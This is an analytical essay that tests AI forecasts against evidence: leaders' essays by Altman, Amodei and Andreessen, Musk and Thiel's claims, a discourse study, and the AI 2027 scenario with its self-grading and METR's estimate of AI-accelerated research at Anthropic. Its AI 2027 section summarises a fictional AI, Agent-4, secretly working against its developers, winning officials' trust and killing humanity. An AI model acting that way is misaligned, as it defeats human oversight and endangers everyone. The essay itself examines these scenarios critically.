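Some decisions hardly depend on the size of the risk. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would be worthwhile whether the risk was 1 per cent or 10. A worldwide ban on large collections of chips would be much harder to justify at 1 per cent than at 10, so the lack of a method for estimating the risk matters most for decisions like this.

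Waiting will not settle who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If we survive to 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent. Our survival would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which automated forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting with a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. A disaster that killed everyone would also kill a billion, so these forecasts contradict Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade. The forecasters have no validated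 method for the largest disasters either, but people can check their record on smaller ones.

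## What company leaders and investors promise, 2021 to 2026

The two companies that Coxon accused of gambling with everyone's lives also make some of the most generous promises about AI. In two widely read essays, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed new taxes for a world of cheap machine labour (*Moore's Law for Everything*, 2021) and announced that the great change had begun (*The Gentle Singularity*, 2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described what might go right in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which shares its title with a critical account of Kurzweil. Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm has money in OpenAI, called for endless growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

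| Essay | Dated or measurable claim | Due by October 2026? | Language of inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Programs that think will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | Yes, and largely true | The revolution is "unstoppable" |
| | They will do assembly-line work within ten years | No | |
| | US companies and land will double in value within ten years | No, but share prices are ahead of schedule | |
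| Andreessen, 2023 | A thousand times more energy each, and 50 billion people | No date given | The growth machine "never ends" |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | An earliest date, so it can hardly fail | The technology's basic development "seems inevitable" |
| | 50 to 100 years of biology in the 5 to 10 years after that | No | |
| Altman, 2025 | 2026 will "likely" bring systems that find new insights | Nearly, and true in mathematics | "The takeoff has started" |
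| | 2027 "may" bring robots that do real-world tasks | No | |

### Half price every two years

Altman's first deadline passed in March 2026. Chatbots now read contracts, and millions of people ask them about their symptoms. Altman deserves credit for the prediction, although a lenient judge could have called it true in 2021, when law firms already used software to review contracts and several apps offered a diagnosis. Those were specialised products, and one general program now does both jobs much better.

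The claim in his title is far bolder. Altman asks readers to imagine that everything, including housing and education, halves in price every two years for decades. After twenty years, a $400,000 house would cost about $390. If this had started when he wrote, prices would now be about a seventh of what they were, but American consumer prices had risen by more than a fifth by the end of 2025. Because he presents the idea only as something to imagine and gives no starting date, the prediction cannot be proved wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with his tax plan, which expects land to become more valuable because its supply is fixed. Robots might build a house for almost nothing, but the buyer would still have to pay for the land.

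The plan itself is more careful. He proposed an annual tax on large companies and private land that would pay every American adult about $13,500 a year after a decade:

1. Companies were worth about $50 trillion and land about $30 trillion.
2. Both double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion.
3. The tax makes them less attractive to own and lowers their value by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion.
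4. A tax of 2.5 per cent raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Divided among 250 million adults, that comes to $13,600 each.

The essay's most precise forecast, a doubling in ten years, depends little on AI. It requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, which Altman says American companies have averaged for a century. The S&P 500 share index rose by about 70 per cent between March 2021 and the end of 2025.

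Altman twice calls the changes "unstoppable" but warns that most people will be worse off if policy does not adapt. He treats the technology as inevitable and leaves open only who benefits from it. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, called the essay "a manifesto of sorts" and recognised tropes that internet promoters had used for decades.

### A curve that looks the same from everywhere

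Altman's second essay, from 2025, opens with the claim that we are already "past the event horizon", which Fortune (2025) reported was hotly debated on social media. One of his dated forecasts has held up well. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Some of the others may contain errors, but it is hard to deny that AI now finds new results in mathematics.

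Altman's argument that the singularity is under way is much weaker. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back, which is true at every point on an exponential curve. If a technology doubles every two years, it will be 32 times better in ten years and was 32 times worse ten years ago, whether the year is 1926 or 2026. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that we have passed a special point. Altman's other image, the event horizon, is such a point, because nothing that crosses it can return, so the two images contradict each other. Fortune (2026) reported that he made a similar remark in July 2026, when he said that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about what comes after superintelligence.

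Altman also writes that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach. Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised the same of electricity in 1954, but households still pay for it by the kilowatt-hour. Readers can check Altman's prediction by comparing OpenAI's prices with the cost of electricity, because he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly that level. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. A thousand queries would then use about a third of a kilowatt-hour, which costs an American household roughly six cents.

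Altman's essay promises that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects that it tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman says that the industry must first solve alignment, but he does not say how, or what happens if it fails. He ends with a wish that we may pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

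### Andreessen's creed

Andreessen's manifesto looks even more like a religious text, and he surely meant it to. Many of its statements begin with "We believe". The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki counts about 108 statements in fifteen parts, the last of which lists 56 "patron saints", including von Neumann, Kurzweil and the two founders of effective accelerationism.

Andreessen argues on the website of his firm, a16z, that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources have limits, so he concludes that technology is "the only perpetual source of growth". At most this shows that if growth lasts for ever, technology must drive it. He still needs a reason to think that growth will last for ever, and the falling productivity of research is evidence that it may not. He adopts Kurzweil's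 law of accelerating returns but wants people to accelerate technology deliberately so that the law is fulfilled, which suggests that the acceleration is not inevitable.

Andreessen wants everyone to reach the American level of energy use and then to multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 9.4 kilowatts each, so eight billion people would use about 75 terawatts at that level and 75,000 terawatts at a thousand times it. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all energy ends up as heat, so if the power came from nuclear reactors, which he favours, it would warm the planet by tens of degrees even without greenhouse gases. With the 50 billion people he also hopes for, the waste heat would be about four times the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun. Most of the industry would have to leave the Earth, and he gives no date for that.

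Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as a political-economic tract, and Gizmodo called it "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism". Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, and one of his headings reads "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". He is right in that his story has no final state. But he also claims that more technology can solve every material problem, including those technology creates. No evidence could disprove this, because he can say that any unsolved problem needs more technology. He does not seem to have changed his mind, since Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted their discussion of the manifesto on New Year's Day.

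### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

No company has shown that it has such a system. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the definition and said that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away.

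What sets *Machines of Loving Grace* apart is that Amodei asks what intelligence cannot speed up. He lists five limits:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
- Sometimes the data do not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better computer can predict them only slightly further ahead.
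- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow things down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these over time. He forecasts that AI will make biological discoveries happen ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He argues that most progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes.

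The evidence is suggestive but thin. The same people may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good students. CRISPR looks obvious now because it worked, but nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising and failed.

Waiting for experiments is the harder problem. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over four years, which is only about two and a half times as fast. Amodei proposes running many projects at once. Each project still takes as long, but ten times as many projects can produce ten times as many results once the first ones finish. This works if most discoveries do not depend on one another, as he believes, and if there are enough laboratories and patients.

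Some of his figures don't follow from the trends he cites. He writes that a 95 per cent reduction in cancer seems possible, and that we are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century because death rates fall by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87 per cent in a century and take about 148 years to fall by 95 per cent. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. The oldest person on record died at 122. He concedes that we might double the human lifespan within the ten years without knowing it, since somebody would have to live that long to confirm it.

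### Does Amodei keep to his own warning?

Amodei says he usually avoids writing about the benefits of AI. He is put off by company leaders who talk as though it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms.

He heeds this for most of the essay. He says that everything in it could easily be wrong, leaves mind uploading out of his ten-year window, and calls his hope of 20 per cent annual growth in poor countries a "dream scenario". He never presents Anthropic as humanity's saviour. He is almost gloomy about politics, seeing no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy and calling the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

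In the last two pages, by contrast, he says that his vision is "overdetermined", as if every attempt to imagine a good world led to roughly the same place. He calls the values of the Culture, the galactic civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction, "a winning strategy". He says that simple moral intuitions lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law, where humanity "was already headed", and that AI makes "the destination clearer". He predicts that people will weep when they see it, and calls it "a thing of transcendent beauty".

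This is teleology, though Amodei softens it by saying it may be only a statistical tendency. It also contradicts his chapter on politics, because democracy can't be both unlikely to win and the outcome history was already heading toward. He follows his own warning about companies, but ignores his warning about religious language at the point where he runs out of evidence.

### Fourteen texts, seven authors

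Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for this kind of language systematically. He identified an "AI executive elite" of nineteen people: heads and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and the chip-maker Nvidia, partners in large investment firms, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He then found 32 essays, articles and book chapters, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017, in which they discussed the effects of technology on society. From these he chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written the most and most often.

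He labelled individual sentences with codes, such as one for a near-utopian future and another for technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Other codes recorded how the author responded to worries. After adjusting for length and giving some codes double weight, he added up the points in favour of technological supremacy (P) and against it (A), and calculated

adherence = P − A

balance = (the smaller of P and A) / (P + A)

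A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. The authors differed widely on this scale. Andreessen was extreme and one-sided, whereas Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because it combines utopian hopes with doubts about technology and nontechnical solutions.

His main finding is that ten of the fourteen texts combine the near-utopian future with technology as the driver of progress. He argues that this combination makes rapid development seem both desirable and unavoidable. In thirteen texts, the author also acknowledges risks and then answers them in a way that favours technology. Andreessen acknowledges no risks in his manifesto.

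The result fits the essays above, but the study is small. Even if the fourteen texts were a random sample, ten out of fourteen would be compatible with a true share between about 42 and 92 per cent. The sample is not random, because Pérez-Urbina chose people who write a lot about the subject, and two texts by one author are not independent. Musk wrote nothing that qualified. A long essay is also more likely than a short one to contain both ideas. Pérez-Urbina reports no second coder and describes his paper as discourse against the doctrine. The finding about risk is the least surprising, because most people who raise a problem also propose a solution, and engineers propose technical ones.

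### Money in 2036, and the Antichrist

Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, prefers interviews and short posts. In November 2025 he told an investment forum that currency would become irrelevant at some point, and recommended the Culture novels, which Amodei also admires and in which nobody uses money. In 2026 he predicted that money would not matter in 2036.

This prediction has a date, unlike most of the claims in the essays, but "matter" is vague. Musk agrees that energy and materials will still be limited. Even if machines made food and clothes almost free, people would still want more houses by the sea than there are, and would need some way to decide who gets them. Altman's plan assumes this, because it taxes scarce land in dollars. We could count the prediction as false if most people still pay rent in 2036.

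Musk's record on dates is poor. In 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020, but Tesla did not carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat until 2025. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a ten-year pay award for him that could be worth about $1 trillion. He has said he wants the votes that come with the shares, which would matter even in a world without money, so the award does not necessarily mean that he doubts his own prediction.

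Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, refers directly to the biblical apocalypse. In four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, which newspapers reported from recordings, he spoke of the Antichrist as a literal evil ruler who appears in the last days. He argued that such a ruler would gain power today by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wants to stop science, and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

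A world authority strong enough to stop everyone from building AI might also be strong enough to oppress everyone, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. This political argument doesn't depend on the Bible, and it is a serious and fair objection to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But international inspectors have checked nuclear sites since the 1950s without becoming a world government, so whether the authority becomes oppressive depends on how states design it.

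Thiel's use of the Antichrist makes his argument harder to test. The Antichrist is a deceiver who seems good, so an honest regulator and a diabolical one would look the same. Anyone who gave a true warning about AI and proposed international control would also match Thiel's description.

### Salesmen who mean it

Many readers think these texts are mostly advertising. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is friendlier, but still points out that he is hardly disinterested and means to persuade as well as inform.

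The writer Cal Newport, in a passage quoted by ayjay (2025), judges Altman by his actions. In 2021 Altman foresaw an enormous shift of power from labour to capital. Four years later, Newport says, he was betting his company on selling advertisements alongside AI slop and pornography. Comparing a leader's predictions with his actions is a useful test, but the result here is unclear. A company that expects to build superintelligence at vast expense needs income in the meantime, so it might sell advertisements whether or not its leader believed his prediction.

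Better evidence comes from what people said before they had anything to sell, and from the sacrifices they made. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He helped pay for a trial that gave a thousand low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. He also defended his tax ideas in public against a specialist, as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* records. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Thiel has little to gain commercially from lecturing on the Antichrist.

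Most of these people probably believe, broadly, what they say. Self-interest is more likely to affect which of their beliefs they publish, and when. Altman's 2015 warning and his 2025 essay are about the same technology, and he could have held both views all along, but only the second would reassure potential customers and investors.

### What can be paced

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had begun to improve AI across the industry. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had expected this to happen but to matter less than readers might imagine. He now called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what its competitors did.

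Calling a technology inevitable can mean that somebody will build it eventually, that it will come by a certain date, or that its effects are fixed. Amodei's new essay is compatible with the first meaning, and he had always said that people could change how dangerous the technology would be. But if companies can agree to go slower, they can change the date, so a smooth curve of progress can't be relied on to predict it.

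Altman, who had called the revolution unstoppable, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, then signed a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

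The sales-talk reading can explain even this, since a leading company gains if everyone agrees to slow down while it is ahead. It less easily explains delays that a company imposes on itself. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and a month later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model after internal safety tests. Vinge thought that competition would make such restraint pointless. These delays show that companies can put off training or a release by weeks or months, but no leading company has yet held back for years while a rival went ahead.

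## AI 2027: a dramatic scenario that its authors grade and revise

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read scenario about advanced AI, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month from the middle of 2025. OpenBrain has to choose between holding back and staying ahead of a Chinese rival. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments.

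The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. The last column shows how much faster the company's algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps programmers who manage it carefully | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | Does the best programmer's job, faster and cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with people giving advice | 10 times |
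| September 2027 | Beats any human at AI research | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Far surpasses the best human at every mental task | Not given |

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of the models. By September, safety researchers have evidence that the newest one, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Somebody leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

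The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that wins the trust of nearly everyone in power, and in 2030 the AI that now runs the world kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better.

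### How to turn a time horizon into a date

AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman programmer partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI usually succeeds at tasks that take people a short time and fails at long ones. Its time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time on the stricter version.

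If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a target is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

If the best AI in March 2025 can do one-hour tasks and the target is tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, reaching it requires about eleven doublings of task length.

- With a doubling every seven months, they take 77 months, and the AI reaches the target in August 2031.
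- With a doubling every four months, they take 44 months, and it gets there in November 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues cited both rates, the slower one for 2019 to 2024 and the faster one since. In this example, both rates give dates well after March 2027. They reached that date by assuming that each doubling would take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, eleven doublings take 27 months, and the date becomes June 2027.

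On this curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028. That is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense that Kurzweil avoided. The starting point has little effect on the date. If the AI of March 2025 could manage only one-minute tasks, the date would move by about six months, compared with nearly two years if the horizon doubled steadily every four months.

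A critic who writes as titotal raised such objections to the AI 2027 model in June 2025, and some readers understandably suspected that the authors had chosen the curve to fit the story. Some acceleration is reasonable to expect, since a programmer who can plan a month of work probably needs few new skills to plan two. But that doesn't establish how much to expect, and the model's answer depends heavily on the amount. The graph published with the scenario also contained a mistake, which the authors acknowledged when they replaced it in December 2025.

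Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since become more critical of the method themselves, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Specifically, they extrapolate uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as a doubling.

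In May 2026 METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached about that level. Its measurements therefore can't show whether AI is approaching the horizons of months or years that the scenario requires.

### Marking 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

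| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, up from 72 | 74.5 per cent |
| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals | Zero to two months |

The figure of 65 per cent depends on several choices. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category. The result for the time horizon depends on which of their two curves one uses. It was on schedule against a typical run of their original model that reached the March 2027 date, moving at 1.04 times that pace, but a third too slow against the faulty graph, at 0.66 times the pace.

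Their score for uplift has a different problem. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. In a reply on its blog, AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 had been too high. Measured from that estimate, progress looked slower than it was.

The authors graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but much more strictly. They did not count their SWE-bench prediction as a near miss, and they noted that a long paragraph about how companies train models was easy to get right because it was already true at publication. They also used the result to revise their dates. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the change from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved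 it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a preliminary estimate of a faster pace, about 75 per cent of the scenario's.

In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo foresaw that models would reason in written steps, that training runs would cost $100 million and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. AI 2027 says he also got many things wrong.

### Later, then earlier

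Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, not their median (the date by which they thought the chances were even). Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year a smaller one can have a median well into the 2030s.

Their medians have moved in both directions.

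| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman programmer | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of programming | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of programming | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The latest change is larger than it looks because the milestones differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines full automation as the point at which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Lifland had expected a superhuman researcher in about 2030, which is harder to build because it has to replace the people who decide which experiments to run.

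The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The biggest reason for the change was a new report from METR.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Before that report, the evidence for the story's central mechanism was mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it found no sustained doubling of its pace. In the same month, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

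METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of tests had since grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

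Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of their story. A rough check using the story's own figures gives a shorter lead. They attribute half of normal progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If computing power grows as usual, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress rises from 1.9 times the normal rate at the end of 2026 to 3 times during January 2027, so it passes 2.4 two or three months after METR's measurement. Lifland and colleagues may have used a different method, but both calculations put Anthropic ahead of the fictional company. Few people expected this. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had put the probability of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

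The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests, since METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the polls show how far people's sense of their own speed can differ from their company's progress.

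Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but one of the most important forecasts about AI now relies largely on evidence the public can't see.

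A doubled pace also doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, because a feedback loop can speed up progress for a while and then die out, as in the comparison with nuclear fission. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its staff also learned that people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

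In the story, the last thing the machines lack is research taste, the ability to choose good questions and experiments. A new test called TasteVal measures part of it. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline on eight tasks from AI development at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Partly because of this result, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, moved his forecast for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027. But TasteVal's developers chose the problems, so the test does not measure whether an AI would choose good ones.

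The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that its AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would imply. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, whereas real work is messy. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. If so, whether events keep following the scenario depends on how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

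In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an earlier critique, predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR's report makes this prediction look less likely than it did, though it could still hold under a strict reading of "meaningfully".

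### Why the story feels more likely than it is

Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, but the second group gave it about three times the probability. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

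The scenario supplies reasons all the way through. These probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier events have happened.

| Event | Probability | All events so far |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman programmer exists by March 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| It leads to superintelligence before 2028 | 30% | 6% |
| The superintelligence works against its makers | 50% | 3% |
| They keep using it in spite of the warnings | 50% | 1.5% |
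| China stole an earlier model in February 2027 | 20% | 0.3% |

None of these events is absurd, but the chance of the whole chain is 1 in 333. The danger is higher than that because most of the details are optional. The theft could fail, or happen in May, without changing the ending. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and the third and fourth probabilities stay at 50 per cent each, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Someone can reasonably be almost sure that events won't follow the story in *AI 2027* and still be very worried about the danger it describes.

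In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine. He is right that details expose gaps. An author who has to say which committee votes on what will notice that somebody needs the authority to stop the project. But this mainly helps the people writing the scenario. Someone who reads only the finished story gets the vivid details without seeing the alternatives the authors rejected.

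### A war game or a briefing?

The difference between taking part in the exercise and reading the result matters most in government. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Parts of it resemble an intelligence briefing. It gives OpenBrain 20 per cent of the world's computing power and its Chinese rival 10 per cent, and describes spies copying a model in under two hours and the Pentagon planning attacks on Chinese data centres. A defence official could easily take invented numbers for estimates of what China can do. The official might also conclude that America has to race, even though racing leads to everyone's death in the story.

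*AI 2027* compares itself to the American military's war games about Taiwan and says that neither of its endings is a recommendation. It also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. The comparison is only partly convincing, because planners can play a war game many times with different results, while the published story has one main line until October 2027 and two endings. A second scenario from the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a more substantial reply because it describes what the team thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement, with each able to verify the ban, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

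### An honest apocalypse

*AI 2027* is structured like an apocalyptic story. As in Yudkowsky's story, a few insiders see what is coming, but here a single decision determines which of two futures follows. In the race ending, machines have covered the Earth with laboratories by 2035, and creatures bred from humans sit in offices there and approve of everything.

But a text can have that shape and still be an honest forecast. Scholars date the visions in the Book of Daniel partly by where they stop being accurate, because the author presented past events as predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues dated their text, included numerical predictions, and later published their misses. They moved their median forecasts later when progress in 2025 fell short of their expectations, although this made their warning less urgent. When METR's report surprised them, they treated the surprise as a failure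 of their model and began looking for the cause, even though it made their original date look better.

This defence covers only the part of the story that somebody can check. The authors say that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and accurate predictions about revenue or programming tests would not show that a superintelligence would want to kill us. Their latest change relies heavily on a single report, and most of that report's best evidence is secret. Moving the median by about three years on that basis may be right, but it suggests that the earlier median was not very firm either.

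If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that will count against their new forecast, though not decisively, since a median date leaves about a 50% chance that the event comes later. They would have a better excuse if companies had slowed down, because the forecast assumes that they won't. The authors could keep that excuse from covering every possible result by stating now how much delay a pause of a given length would justify.

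## Does the story take the place of evidence?

Symbolic certainty is a label for confidence that comes from the form of a story or image (a curve, a destiny, a last battle) and not from evidence. Many critics accuse writers about AI of it, usually in passing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The general charge combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

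1. The key terms are so loose that nothing could count against the prediction.
2. A curve or a metaphor stands in for a mechanism.
3. Writers cite expert opinion as evidence, although the experts may be repeating the same belief.
4. People who feel certain act in ways that make the prediction look true.

Even if all four are right, superintelligence could still arrive when predicted. They would show only that people have less reason to expect it than they think.

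### Three questions behind the forecasts

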